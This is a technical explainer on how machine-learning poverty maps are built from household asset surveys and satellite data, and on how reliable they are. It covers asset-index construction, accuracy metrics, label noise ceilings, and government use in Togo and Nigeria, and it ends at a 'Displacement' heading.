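# Reliability of machine-learning poverty maps: checking predictions against household surveys, moving models between countries, and the limits of asset-index labels

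## How a machine-learning poverty map is made

A poverty map estimates poverty or wealth for every small area of a country or continent. To make one with machine learning, interviewers survey a limited number of villages, and a model learns how the results relate to satellite and other sensor data for the same places. The model then predicts poverty or wealth in the places nobody visited, which make up most of the map. Governments and aid agencies mostly want these maps to decide where scarce money should go first.

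### Why anyone predicts poverty

Interviewing people is the direct way to find out where the poor live, but it is expensive. Most of the survey data behind these maps comes from the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS), a programme of standardised household interviews. *Poverty Mapping* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the DHS has run more than 400 surveys in over 90 low- and middle-income countries since 1984, and that an annual survey in a single country costs US$1.5 to 2 million. Even so, coverage is patchy. *Combining satellite imagery and machine learning to predict poverty* (Jean, Burke and colleagues, 2016) reports that between 2000 and 2010, 39 of 59 African countries ran fewer than two surveys that could yield a nationally representative poverty figure, and 14 ran none.

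Even a good recent survey visits only some parts of a country. *Microestimates of wealth for all low- and middle-income countries* (Chi, Fang and colleagues, 2022) reports that Nigeria's Demographic and Health Survey, then the latest, reached 13.8% of the country's wards, its smallest administrative units. Togo's surveys gave reliable figures nationally and for its five regions, which is little help to a government choosing among several hundred cantons.

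Small area estimation, an older statistical method, fits a model of household consumption to the survey and then applies it to every household in the census. It needs a reasonably recent census, whereas satellite images are available even for countries without one. Censuses come about once a decade at best. According to the World Bank's 2024 review *Scaling Up Social Assistance Where Data Is Scarce*, when the pandemic began the newest census dated from 1984 in the Democratic Republic of Congo, 2006 in Nigeria and 2010/11 in Togo. Congo's population had more than tripled since its census. Exemplars in Global Health cites a World Bank figure that roughly half of low-income countries had held no census in ten years.

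### One village, from interview to grid cell

The map by Chi and colleagues is a good example because it covers 135 countries and anyone can download it. A rural village in one of the 56 countries that supplied their survey data can illustrate how the map was made.

The village enters the data as a survey cluster, a small group of neighbouring households, roughly a village or an urban neighbourhood, that a survey samples together. Interviewers visit about 22 households per cluster on average (the full data set has 1,457,315 households in 66,819 clusters). Each interview takes several hours and, among many questions on health, includes 15 on assets and housing, such as electricity, a refrigerator, the type of toilet and the material of the floor. The DHS combines those answers into one wealth score per household, scaled so that each country's average is zero and its standard deviation is one.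 Suppose the households in this village average −0.6. That number is the label, the survey value that the model learns to predict and is later tested against. It means the village is below its own country's average, but it can't be used to compare the village with one in another country, because each country has its own zero.

The next step is to find the village in overhead images. The DHS publishes coordinates for each cluster, but only after moving them at random to protect people's privacy. This displacement is up to 2 km in towns and up to 5 km in the countryside, according to Chi and colleagues. Nobody outside the survey programme therefore knows exactly which patch of land the −0.6 describes. Chi and colleagues divide the world into cells 2.4 km wide. To be fairly sure of including the true location, they describe an urban cluster by a block of 2 × 2 cells and a rural one by a block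 of 4 × 4, nearly 10 km on a side.

The researchers describe each cell with 112 numbers. A hundred of them come from a satellite photograph of the cell, which the researchers shrink to 256 × 256 pixels of about 9 metres each and run through a 50-layer neural network trained to predict the hashtags on 3.5 billion public Instagram pictures. They discard the hashtag predictions and keep the 2,048 numbers in the network's second-to-last layer, which summarize the shapes and textures in the photograph. They then compress these to 100 numbers, which retain 97% of the variation. The other 12 numbers cover such things as road density, elevation, rainfall, and the cell towers, Wi-Fi points and types of mobile device that Facebook detects through its users. The researchers average each number over the block, giving more weight to cells where more people live, and rescale the results within each country.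 The village is then one row of data, with 112 inputs and a label of −0.6.

The model, a gradient-boosted regression tree, trains on 66,819 such rows. It consists of a long series of decision trees, each of which sorts villages by yes-or-no questions about the inputs (is the road density above some value?). Each new tree is trained to reduce the errors left by the earlier ones. The researchers then run the model on the 112 numbers for every populated cell in the 135 countries, which produces wealth scores for roughly 19.1 million cells. They merge cells that have ten or fewer inhabitants with their neighbours, again for privacy. The public version, Meta's *Relative Wealth Index*, covers nearly 100 countries.

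Of the 135 countries on the map, 79 contributed no survey, so the estimates there rely on relationships the model learned in other countries. The map is also finer than its training data, because it scores each cell separately while each rural training example averages over sixteen cells. Chi and colleagues could test this extra detail only in Togo, Nigeria and Kenya, where they had exact household locations, and there it seemed to cause little loss of accuracy. Some of the surveys date from as early as 2000, while most of the inputs describe 2018.

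### The kinds of model

Nearly all of these maps follow the same route. What differs is mainly the description of each place that goes into the model.

The simplest description of a place is its brightness at night. Lit-up places tend to be richer, and satellites measure light everywhere in the same way. But brightness works badly for telling poor places apart. Jean and colleagues plotted consumption against night lights in four African countries and found that places near and below the international poverty line, then $1.90 a day, were almost uniformly dark. A crowded poor district can also look as bright as a thinly settled rich one.

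A researcher can instead extract features by hand, such as roads, buildings and vegetation, and relate them statistically to the survey. The University of Edinburgh's *Using Earth Observation and Machine Learning for poverty mapping* compares this approach with neural networks that take in raw images. Hand-made features let a researcher explain why the model rated a village as poor, but the work often takes local expertise and is hard to extend to large areas. The networks don't need that expertise, but their predictions are much harder to explain.

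Jean and colleagues brought raw daytime images into the field in 2016. Their difficulty was that a survey covers only hundreds of places per country, while image networks usually need vastly more examples than that. They got round it in three steps:

- They started from a network that could already sort ordinary photographs into 1,000 categories and so could pick out edges, corners and the like.
- They retrained it to guess, from a daytime satellite image, how bright the same place is at night. Night lights exist for the whole globe, so examples were plentiful.
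- They dropped the guess about brightness, kept the image features that the network had formed on the way, and fitted a simple regression from those features to the survey values of the clusters.

Night lights are used only to train the network. In learning to predict them, the network came to respond to roads, water, farmland and built-up areas, some of which vary among poor villages where night lights do not. The study covered Nigeria, Tanzania, Uganda, Malawi and Rwanda.

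In 2020, Yeh and colleagues trained a network directly on the survey labels. Members of that team told the Stanford King Center that the 2016 work had used costly high-resolution images at a pilot scale, while the new model used free public images, including ones from past years, and covered about two dozen African countries.

Mixed-data models such as that of Chi and colleagues add other sources to satellite images. Five of the ten most important inputs in their model concern mobile connectivity, and a version with satellite data alone did worse. However, the model depends partly on a company's data about its own users, who do not represent everyone. A more recent model, from researchers at the Asian Development Bank and the World Data Lab, combines day and night images with data on air pollution, land temperature and the locations of schools, hospitals and businesses. Development Asia's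 *How AI and Satellites are Transforming Poverty Analysis* describes how they trained it for Indonesia on official poverty rates for villages and districts, whereas most other maps use asset scores.

The newest development is the satellite foundation model, a large network trained on huge archives of satellite data without survey labels. It turns any patch of land into a short list of numbers. Google DeepMind's AlphaEarth Foundations, from 2025, supplies 64 numbers per year for each 10-metre square. In the pipeline above, numbers like these would replace the Instagram network and its 100 image features. That could well improve the inputs and would certainly save work. The labels would still come from the same survey clusters and have the same errors, which a better image model should not be expected to fix.

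### Two meanings of "poor", and three scores

An asset index summarises a household's possessions, housing and utilities in one number, as a proxy for long-run wealth. A household is in consumption poverty if its consumption falls below a poverty line, and most official poverty rates in poor countries use this measure.

Whichever of the two a map predicts, its makers report how well the predictions match survey values, usually with one of three scores.

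R² is one minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the labels. A perfect map scores 1, a map that gives every village the average label scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

r² is the squared correlation between predictions and labels. It measures how closely the two follow a straight line, and any upward or downward line will do.

Rank correlation compares only the order. It equals 1 whenever the predictions put the villages in the right sequence from poorest to richest.

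Four villages are enough to pull the scores apart. Their true values are 1, 2, 3 and 4, which have a variance of 1.25.

| Predictions | Mean squared error | R² | r² | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1 | 0.20 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 3, 10 | 9 | −6.2 | 0.78 | 1 |

In the second row, every village is predicted to be one point too rich. R² falls to 1 − 1/1.25 = 0.20, and r² does not change. In the third row, one large overestimate for the richest village lowers R² sharply and r² less, while the villages are still ranked correctly. Which score matters depends on the use. A ministry that will pay the 100 poorest districts needs the correct ranking. If it wants to know how many districts fall below a fixed line, it also needs accurate levels, which a high r² does not guarantee.

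Published papers do not always distinguish R² from r². Chi and colleagues report an "R²" when they compare their map with censuses, but the figure is the population-weighted r² of a regression line fitted through the points. They had little choice, because the census index and the predicted index have different scales. They also cite Filmer and Pritchett, who found that the rank correlation between households' assets and consumption, measured in the same survey, ranged from 0.43 in Pakistan to 0.64 in Nepal. A map that predicted assets perfectly could therefore still rank many households wrongly by consumption.

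### Who has used the maps

The clearest case is Togo, whose government wanted in 2020 to extend Novissi, an emergency cash programme, to the rural poor. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Using Mobile Phone and Satellite Data to Target Emergency Cash Transfers* explains that the government had no poverty map at the level of the canton, the country's smallest administrative unit. Researchers built one with the 112 inputs of Chi and colleagues but, according to the World Bank, used a different label, average consumption per cell, taken from 6,172 households in the 2018–19 national survey. They predicted consumption for every cell, calculated a population-weighted average for each canton, and ranked the cantons. The programme started with the 100 poorest and later added the next 100. Within those cantons, a separate model used phone records to choose individuals. J-PAL's *Using machine learning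 and mobile phone data to improve the speed* reports that the charity GiveDirectly provided US$4 million for the poorest 10% of households in the first 100 cantons. The programme could not reach people without phones, however good the map was. Pritadrajati (2026), in *Can better poverty prediction lead to better social protection?*, reports that 15% of people lived in households without a phone.

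Chi and colleagues wrote in 2022 that Nigeria's government was using their estimates as the basis for programmes that paid benefits to millions of poor families. The World Bank's later, more guarded account says officials feared that singling out areas would look like favouritism, so they sent text-message invitations well beyond the places the map marked as priorities. In the follow-up programme, the quotas for each local government area reflect both poverty and the government's wish to spread the programme more widely, and the satellite map ranks wards only within those areas. Governments probably use such maps this way in general, as one input for choosing places within larger areas whose shares other considerations have already settled. *Geographic microtargeting of social assistance with high-resolution poverty maps*, by Smythe and Blumenstock, reports that these maps can improve the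 targeting of Nigerian cash transfers, but it tested a purer form of map-based targeting than the government adopted.

Kinshasa's map, which people often list alongside these two, used no survey labels. The Congolese team had no household consumption data to train a model on, so they combined satellite-based measures of crowding, precarious buildings, building density and flood risk with an estimate of access to jobs. The resulting index picked out 71 of the city's 369 neighbourhoods, home to 43% of its people. When the World Bank wrote its review, nobody yet knew how well the index matched actual poverty.

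Outside cash programmes, the Asian Development Bank's work in Indonesia and the Maldives is still a study, with training sessions for national statistical offices. Researchers in other fields also use the public maps. *Social implications of the 30×30 global conservation target* (2026) checks its findings against several of them, including the Relative Wealth Index. Payments based on a satellite map are still rare. Writing in November 2026, Pritadrajati uses Novissi, a programme then about six years old, as the example.

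## Building the wealth label from household assets

The example village's label of −0.6 is an average of household scores, and each household's score is a weighted sum of the things it owns and the services it has. The DHS scores assets because it does not ask what people earn or spend. Questions about money take up a lot of interview time, and the answers vary with the season and with what people remember or are willing to admit. The DHS originally asked about assets and housing for health reasons. For example, dirt floors are associated with diarrhoea, and people can hear public-health messages on a radio.

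In the late 1990s, the World Bank economists Deon Filmer and Lant Pritchett turned these answers into a measure of wealth. They had to decide how much weight to give each asset. In *Estimating Wealth Effects Without Expenditure Data—or Tears*, Filmer and Pritchett (2001) considered weighting all assets equally, which they thought arbitrary, and weighting them by price, which the surveys do not record. They chose principal component analysis, a statistical procedure that derives the weights from how assets occur together. The DHS adopted this method, and so did the makers of most of the other indices below.

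### Computing a score

1. Code every answer as a number. A yes/no item becomes 1 or 0. A question with several possible answers, such as the type of toilet, usually becomes several yes/no items.
2. Standardise each item by subtracting its average over all households and dividing by its standard deviation.
3. Find the first principal component. This is the weighted sum of the standardised items that varies most from household to household, among all sets of weights whose squares add up to one.
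4. Score each household with those weights: score = w₁(a₁ − m₁)/s₁ + w₂(a₂ − m₂)/s₂ + …, where a is the household's answer, m and s are the item's average and standard deviation, and w is its weight.
5. Average the scores of the surveyed households in the cluster. This is the label, and it carries some random noise because it rests on only 22 or so households.

Step 3 uses only R, the table of correlations between the items. The weights w solve Rw = λw for the largest possible λ, which equals the variance of the resulting score. Dividing λ by the number of items gives the share of the total variation that the score captures. An asset therefore gets a large weight if it tends to go together with other assets that have large weights, regardless of its price. Calling the result "wealth" assumes that wealth is the main thing the assets have in common, and Filmer and Pritchett say that nobody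 can test this directly.

Filmer and Pritchett's index used 21 items from India's 1992–93 survey of about 88,000 households. Owning a clock raised a household's score by 0.54 and owning a car raised it by 1.21, although the car's weight (0.129) was only about half the clock's (0.270). The car added more because the index divides each item's weight by the item's standard deviation, which was small for cars since only 1.2% of households had one.

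### A small example

This example uses eight invented households in two villages, A and B. Only village A is on the electricity grid. The index uses four items, and half of the households have each one. Each item therefore has a mean and a standard deviation of 0.5, so its standardised value is +1 for households that have it and −1 for those that don't.

| Household | Electricity | Television | Cement floor | Farmland | Score, all four items | Score without farmland | Score without electricity |
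|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | 0.95 | 1.22 | 1.15 |
| A2 | yes | yes | yes | no | 1.34 | 1.22 | 1.15 |
| A3 | yes | yes | no | no | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0 |
| A4 | yes | no | yes | no | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0 |
| B1 | no | yes | yes | yes | 0.11 | 0.41 | 1.15 |
| B2 | no | no | no | yes | −1.34 | −1.22 | −1.15 |
| B3 | no | no | no | yes | −1.34 | −1.22 | −1.15 |
| B4 | no | no | no | no | −0.95 | −1.22 | −1.15 |
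| Village A average | | | | | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| Village B average | | | | | −0.88 | −0.82 | −0.58 |

Electricity, television and cement floor correlate with one another at 0.5. Farmland correlates at −0.5 with electricity and at 0 with the other two. The weights are 0.61 for electricity, 0.52 each for television and floor, and −0.28 for farmland, with λ = 2.09. (The electricity weight can be checked by computing 0.61 + 0.5 × 0.52 + 0.5 × 0.52 + 0.5 × 0.28 = 1.27, which is 2.09 × 0.61.) Household A2's score is 0.61 + 0.52 + 0.52 + 0.28 = 1.93. Dividing by the standard deviation of the scores, 1.44, gives the 1.34 in the table.

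Household B4 owns nothing, yet it ranks above B2 and B3, which own land. The procedure has no information about what land is worth. In these data, households that own land tend not to have electricity, so owning land lowers the score.

Removing farmland makes the three remaining weights equal, and B4 drops to the same score as its neighbours. Removing electricity instead has a larger effect. Farmland's weight drops to zero, because electricity was the only item it correlated with. B1, which presumably runs its television off a battery, moves from fifth place to joint first, and the gap between the two villages shrinks from 1.77 to 1.15 standard deviations. Adding an item also changes the other weights.

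Changing one item matters less when an index has 21. Filmer and Pritchett rebuilt their index without water and toilets, and the new household ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with the old one. When they cut the list to eight consumer durables, the correlation was 0.79, and 80% of the households originally in the poorest 40% stayed in that group.

How the analyst codes the answers may matter more than which items are on the list. *Issues in the construction of wealth indices* (Howe, Hargreaves and Huttly, 2008) built five indices from the same 12 items for about 11,000 households in Malawi. Two indices that kept the full detail of each question but used different weighting methods put 76% of households in the same wealth fifth. Collapsing each question to a yes or no, while still using principal components, left only 42% of households in the same fifth as before. Deciding whether a roofless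 latrine counts as a toilet therefore probably deserves more of a map-maker's time than choosing an algorithm.

The share of variation captured is a poor guide to an index's quality. It was 26% in India, and Howe and colleagues note that it is often below 20%. Shorter lists of items tend to capture a larger share. The toy index captures 52% with four items and 67% without farmland. For Togo, *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* reports 31.5% for an index of 24 items and 53.5% for an index of 10 items from a later phone survey, but few people would conclude that the ten items measured wealth better. Because the two Togolese indices have different items and weights, a household's score on one can't be compared with a score on the other.

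### Choosing a scale

The standard DHS wealth index comes with the data and uses everything the survey asked. It is the natural choice for ranking places within one country at one date. But the index has a different zero point in each survey, so the example village's −0.6 can't be compared with scores from another country or from another survey of the same country.

Rutstein and Staveteig (2014), in *Making the Demographic and Health Surveys Wealth Index Comparable*, convert wealth scores from different surveys to a common scale, with Vietnam's 2002 survey as the baseline. They found eight anchor points that most surveys share. Four mark levels of poverty, based on the number of basic needs, such as adequate sanitation, that a household lacks. The other four are the scores at which half of households own a television, a refrigerator, a car or a landline. A straight line fitted through a survey's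 anchors converts its scores to the Vietnamese scale. For Benin in 2006, the converted score was −0.67 + 0.81 × the Beninese score.

A household at −0.6 in Benin therefore sits at about −1.16 on the Vietnamese scale, well below the −0.91 cutoff for Vietnam's poorest fifth. A Vietnamese household at −0.6 is in the second-poorest fifth. Of Benin's population, 53.7% fell below the Vietnamese cutoff. If a model is trained on raw DHS scores from both countries, its training data gives the same score to quite different living standards. The conversion fixes this if owning a television or a landline indicates roughly the same level of wealth everywhere, which is a fairly strong assumption.

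The International Wealth Index (IWI) avoids conversion by fixing the weights once. Smits and Steendijk (2015), in *The International Wealth Index (IWI)*, derived them from 2.1 million households in 97 countries and scaled them to run from 0 to 100. The index covers twelve items, and Global Data Lab's *Computing IWI* publishes every weight, so anyone can score a household by hand. Suppose a family has a phone, a bicycle, an earth floor, water from a borehole, a latrine with a slab, two sleeping rooms and no electricity. The sum is:

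25.00 (constant) + 7.13 (phone) + 1.85 (bicycle) + 4.12 (a cheap household good, which the rules credit to anyone with a phone) − 2.30 (water) − 7.56 (floor) − 1.09 (toilet) + 0.38 (rooms) = 27.53

An electricity connection adds 8.06 points to a household's score, regardless of its country or what its neighbours own. If a survey left out one question, an adjusted formula gives scores that correlate at about 0.98 or 0.99 with those from the full version.

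Global Data Lab acknowledges in its *Frequently Asked Questions about IWI* that fixed weights can go out of date, but expects this to take a long time because the weights hardly changed when the index's developers recomputed them for different regions and periods. In *Beyond Point Predictions*, Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues (2026) use the IWI as the label for about 70,000 neighbourhoods in 38 African countries, with surveys from roughly 1990 to 2020. They associate a score near 18 with basic floors and few durable goods, and a score near 47 with televisions and refrigerators.

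A map-maker can also pool many surveys, keep the questions they have in common, and run one principal component analysis on all the data. Zheng, Higuera-Mendieta and colleagues (2026), in *A satellite foundation model for improved wealth monitoring*, did this with DHS data from 34 African countries, covering 89 combinations of country and year. They kept only assets with at most 10% of values missing, and the resulting index correlated at 0.95 or more with indices built from other asset lists. Rutstein and Staveteig object that a pooled index leaves out questions that only some surveys include, and that its weights change each time it is recomputed with a new survey. Freezing the weights solves the second problem, but the index then becomes outdated, as the IWI does.

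| Index | Source of the weights | What it allows | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| DHS wealth index | Each survey separately | Ranking places within one country and survey, with every item that the survey asked about | Comparing scores between countries or years |
| International Wealth Index | Fixed, from 97 countries | Comparing any two countries or years; scoring a new survey without new analysis | Counting land, livestock or any other item outside the twelve |
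| Pooled index | All surveys in the pool together | Comparing countries and years in the pool, with an asset list suited to the region | Comparing scores with another pool; adding surveys and recomputing without changing old scores |

### What the index misses or distorts

Much of an asset index measures whether a household is connected to utility networks such as piped water. In the IWI, moving from surface water to a private tap adds 14.3 points. A car adds 4.7, or 11.2 if the household didn't already have the credit for owning an expensive good, which every car owner gets. But even a rich farmer can't easily get a tap where there are no water pipes. Filmer and Pritchett found that their index made rural households look poorer than spending data did. They suggested that the index might be right, because spending data may not allow for how much less such services cost in towns.

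The DHS later responded by adding questions on land and farm animals and by calculating separate urban and rural indices, which it combines into one national scale using the items common to both. Some researchers consider these changes insufficient. *The polychoric dual-component wealth index as an alternative to the DHS index* proposes two components instead of one to address the urban bias, and *Dynamics of inequality in child under-nutrition in Ethiopia* uses a different survey that records rural possessions such as farm implements.

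Land and livestock are still hard to handle in an asset index. Howe and colleagues' index for Malawi gave farmland a negative weight, as did the World Bank's earlier index for the country, for the same reason as in the toy example. The IWI leaves out both land and livestock, so a herder with forty cattle, an earth floor, one sleeping room, no toilet, water from a river and none of the listed goods scores 0.

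Most surveys record whether a household owns an item but not the item's age or value, so a broken-down car counts the same as a new one. Asset indices also leave out household size. The IWI's justification is that a roof or a light bulb serves everyone under it, which is reasonable for housing but less so for one phone shared by ten people. At the bottom of the scale, many households own none of the listed items and get the same or nearly the same score. Howe and colleagues found this clumping in all five of their indices. It is a serious drawback for a map meant to separate the poor from the very poor, and it is why the IWI has an item for cheap goods such as a chair, a table or a clock.

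Assets also change slowly in bad times. A family in a drought will usually eat less before it sells its television, so its asset score may not change while its children go hungry. For tracking poverty through a crisis, the World Bank recommends variables that react quickly, such as consumption indicators, food security and short-term employment. These measures help only if the data are recent. Togo's pandemic map used consumption data from a survey that ended before the pandemic.

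Asset lists that omit new goods can misrank households at the richer end of the scale. Poirier, Bärnighausen and colleagues (2021), in *Is the lack of smartphone data skewing wealth indices in low-income settings?*, interviewed 3,028 households in and around the town of Nouna in Burkina Faso. An index that recorded only whether a household had any mobile phone had a rank correlation of 0.38 with household spending. Adding smartphones, the number of phones and purchases of mobile data raised the correlation to 0.47. Most of the changes in rank were among the richest households, so leaving out these data matters little for a map meant to find the poorest villages. A variant called polychoric principal components treats each answer as a rough measure of an underlying continuous variable. It reached 0.49 with or without the smartphone data, which is a reason to use it whenever the asset list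 is old.

### How well assets agree with consumption

Filmer and Pritchett proposed their index as a proxy for a household's long-run economic position, not as a measure of poverty or current welfare. They regarded consumption as another imperfect proxy for the same thing. On this view, the asset index is not necessarily wrong when it ranks a household very differently from consumption.

They backed this up by testing how well each measure predicted school enrolment. Random error in a predictor makes its effect look smaller than it is, and using a second measure of the same thing can partly correct for this. The asset index's uncorrected effect was 52% of the corrected one in Indonesia and 65% in Pakistan, compared with 29% and 35% for consumption, which suggests more error in the spending data. Nepal showed the opposite pattern, with 37% for assets and 71% for consumption. Sahn and Stifel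 (2003) used surveys from several countries in *Exploring Alternative Measures of Welfare in the Absence of Expenditure Data* and likewise concluded that an asset index measures long-term wealth with less error than spending does and predicts children's health and nutrition.

These tests are weaker because some assets affect the outcome directly. Electric light makes homework easier and clean water prevents illness, so the index could predict schooling and health better without being a better measure of wealth. Filmer and Pritchett raise this problem when they explain why they didn't simply put each asset into a regression.

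Asset indices agree only modestly with consumption in direct comparisons. In Nepal, Indonesia and Pakistan, between 61% and 65% of the households in the poorest 40% by consumption were also in the poorest 40% by assets, against 40% by chance. In Malawi, only 29% of households fell in the same fifth on both measures, against 20% by chance, and about 3% were in the poorest fifth on one measure and the richest on the other. None of the five ways of building the index did noticeably better. Howe and colleagues also cite a rank correlation of 0.37 in Mozambique, and they question whether the index can stand in for consumption at all. Some of the disagreement must come from errors in the consumption data, which rely on long questionnaires and price adjustments, but how much is unknown.

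An asset index can agree better with other poverty measures across places than across households, because differences between individual households partly average out. Across 16 Indian states, the share of people in the nationally poorest 40% by assets had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the official poverty rate. The places on a poverty map are much smaller than states, so agreement there may be weaker.

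In *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps*, Algama, Chandana and colleagues (2026) built an asset index for Sri Lanka from the 2012 census. They started with 109 household and demographic variables, removed those that were redundant or hardly varied, and took the first principal component of the rest. They then averaged the index within each of the country's 331 divisional secretariat divisions, which are mid-sized administrative units, and compared it with an official estimate of the share of people in each division below the consumption poverty line. That estimate came from small area estimation using the same census and a 2012–13 household survey.

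The two rankings had a correlation of 0.649. Of the 25 poorest divisions by consumption, 17 were also among the 25 poorest by assets, compared with about two expected by chance. Errors in the official estimates probably lower the agreement, while the shared census data probably raise it.

The two rankings agreed much more closely at the ends than in the middle. They differed by an average of 12.8 percentile points among the richest and poorest thirds of divisions, and by 28.2 in the middle third. Shuffling one of the rankings at random would produce average differences of about 37 points in the outer thirds and 26 in the middle third. So the asset index separates poor divisions from rich ones well, but within the middle third it appears to do no better than a random order. That would be good enough for a programme that covers the poorest tenth of the country, but not for one whose cut-off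 falls near the middle.

The index fails differently in towns. To train their models, Algama and colleagues labelled an area as poor if its index fell below −3. Under this rule, 1,925 of Sri Lanka's 13,985 smallest administrative units counted as poor, all of them rural. Sri Lanka's cities certainly have poor people, but they tend to live near pipes and power lines, which raise the index.

Asset labels also make a map look more accurate, which makes them tempting to choose. *Developing a Subdistrict-Level Economic Progress Index Using Geospatial Data* (2026), a study from India, compared its satellite-based index with two national surveys. The satellite-based index accounted for 74.3% of the variation between districts in the household wealth index and 51.6% of the variation in (log) consumption. Part of the gap may be sampling error in the consumption survey. Part is probably because satellite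 images show roads, buildings and electric light, and an asset index measures much the same things.

The higher figure would be the wrong one to quote for a ministry that defines poverty by consumption. In Sri Lanka, even a model that reproduced the asset index perfectly would have missed 8 of the 25 divisions with the worst consumption poverty.

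## Measuring the noise in the label and the highest score it allows

The example village's label of −0.6 is based on about 22 households, and a different 22 from the same village would have given a somewhat different number. Label noise is the random difference between a cluster's survey value and its true value. Because of this noise, a model that predicted the village's true average exactly would still differ from the label, which would lower its score. Even a perfect map would therefore score below 1, and the highest score it could get is called the noise ceiling. A map-maker who knows the ceiling can work out how much of a low score comes from the survey and how much from the map.

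### Sampling a few households

A DHS cluster typically contains 100 to 300 households, of which interviewers visit 20 to 30 chosen at random, according to Burgert, Colston and colleagues (2013) in *Geographic Displacement Procedure and Georeferenced Data Release Policy*. The cluster's average score therefore has a sampling error, which tends to be larger when its households differ more. If household scores within the cluster have variance V and interviewers visit n households, the error has variance V/n.

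Household scores on the DHS index have a variance of 1 within each country. If 0.40 of that variance lies between villages and 0.60 between households in the same village, sampling 25 households per village gives a noise variance of 0.60/25 = 0.024, or a standard deviation of 0.155. A label of −0.6 is consistent with a true village average anywhere from about −0.9 to −0.3.

An analyst can estimate both variances from a survey's household file. For the variance within villages, the analyst calculates the variance among households in each cluster and averages it over all clusters. The variance of the cluster averages overstates the variance between villages because it includes sampling noise, so the analyst subtracts V/n from it.

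### Deriving the ceiling

Write the label as y = t + e, where t is the village's true value and e is noise that is unrelated to t and to the model's predictions. A perfect model predicts t. Its covariance with the label is just the variance of t, because e is unrelated to t. Its r² is therefore

var(t)² / [var(t) × (var(t) + var(e))] = var(t) / (var(t) + var(e)).

That ratio is the ceiling. An imperfect model with predictions p has the same covariance with the label as with the truth, again because e is unrelated to p. It follows that

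observed r² = true r² × ceiling.

Label noise multiplies R² by the same factor, because it adds var(e) to both the mean squared error and the variance of the labels. Dividing an observed score by the ceiling therefore estimates the score the model would get against noiseless labels.

With the variances above, the ceiling is 0.40/0.424 = 0.94. It is lower within urban or rural areas alone, because much of the variation between villages comes from urban-rural differences. If the variance between villages is only 0.15 within each group, and neighbours differ as much as before, the ceiling is 0.15/0.174 = 0.86. Smaller samples lower both ceilings. The last row of the table uses the average sample size in the World Bank's Living Standards Measurement Study (LSMS), a set of surveys that some map-makers use alongside the DHS.

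| Households per village | Noise variance | Ceiling, whole country | Ceiling, inside urban or rural areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.024 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| 8 | 0.075 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| 6.4 | 0.094 | 0.81 | 0.62 |

A model with an observed r² of 0.70 would score about 0.74 against labels without sampling noise if each observed label came from 25 households, and about 0.83 if each came from 8. With DHS samples of about 25 households, sampling noise lowers r² across a whole country by only about 0.04, which can't explain much of the gap between 0.70 and 1.

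Label noise also explains little of the drop in scores inside towns or inside the countryside. Suppose a model's errors against the true values have a variance of 0.10 everywhere. Its observed R² is then (0.40 − 0.10)/0.424 = 0.71 for the whole country and (0.15 − 0.10)/0.174 = 0.29 inside the two groups. With perfect labels, the figures would be 0.75 and 0.33. Nearly all of the drop comes from the model making errors of the same size over a narrower range of wealth. *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps* (Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock, 2023) found drops in real maps of ten countries, with rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.83 for whole countries but as low as 0.51 among urban areas and 0.40 among rural ones.

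### Errors made in the interview

Households also give some wrong answers, and interviewers record some answers wrongly. Dillon, Karlan and Udry (2026), in *Bounding Interviewer Effects*, measured this in nine household surveys run by Innovations for Poverty Action. In each survey, a second interviewer re-asked a random subset of households, normally about a tenth, a few questions whose answers should not change within weeks. They used the two sets of answers to estimate a reliability ratio, the share of the variance in recorded answers that reflects real differences between households. For asset indices collected face to face, the ratio was 0.91 if both interviews deserve equal trust and 0.70 if the second deserves much more.

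A reliability of 0.70 means that 30% of the variance between households is error. If each household's error is independent of its neighbours' errors, it is already part of the 0.60 within villages, and averaging over 25 households shrinks it to 0.30/25 = 0.012. With a reliability of 0.91, it shrinks to about 0.004. Independent interview error therefore makes up between a sixth and a half of the 0.024.

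Errors that neighbours share are worse than independent ones, because extra interviews in the same village don't reduce them. One team usually interviews a whole cluster, and it might record rough cement floors as earth throughout. A shared error with a variance of 0.02 would lower the ceiling from 0.94 to 0.90. Dillon and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that interviewers' errors were purely random, so some sharing is likely. Their figures probably overstate the problem for the DHS, because they used raw data from before quality checks. Noise is a greater concern for map-makers who collect their own labels by telephone, because asset indices had a reliability of 0.34 by phone and 0.68 face to face on the researchers' simplest measure.

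Data quality also varies within countries. Seidler, Utazi and colleagues (2025), in *Subnational variations in the quality of household survey data in sub-Saharan Africa*, mapped three indicators of error in the DHS of 35 African countries. One was the share of adults whose reported age ends in 0 or 5, which should be about 20%. In Nigeria it ranged from 25.4% in Agege, in Lagos State, to 62.1% in Danmusa, in the north-west. Another was the share of women whose year or month of birth was missing. In Togo, the estimated share rose from 20.4% at 50 km from the nearest well-lit settlement to 35.3% at 200 km.

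Neither measure concerns assets, and the asset data are probably more accurate than these figures suggest, because an interviewer can check a floor by looking at it but can't check a birth date that way. The pattern still matters, because remote villages tend to be poor. If the asset data follow it, the labels are least accurate in the places that a poverty map most needs to get right, and a single ceiling for the whole country would be too high there.

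### Survey and image from different years

When a map-maker pairs a 2012 survey with a 2018 image, the label also leaves out six years of change in village wealth. Change common to all villages lowers R² but not r², while change that varies between villages acts as extra noise and lowers both.

A gap of a few years between the survey and the imagery seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. *Using publicly available satellite imagery and deep learning to understand economic well-being* (Yeh, Perez and colleagues, 2020) found that wealth in the African villages it studied changed on average by only 0.08 standard deviations between survey rounds. Aiken and colleagues used images from 2019 with surveys from 2010 to 2019 and saw no clear link between the size of the gap and accuracy, but this is a weak test because it covers only ten countries, which differ in many other ways.

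Wealth labels can become a poor measure of current wealth within a decade. Zheng and colleagues compared the asset wealth of the same small areas in two censuses ten years apart. The earlier census predicted the later one with an R² of 0.42 in Malawi and −0.71 in Mozambique, where the old values were worse predictions than the later census's average. A general rise or fall in wealth could produce a negative R² by itself, and the squared correlation (r²) may have been considerably higher. Either way, outdated labels affect the map by Chi and colleagues, where the gap between survey and inputs can reach 18 years.

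### Displacement

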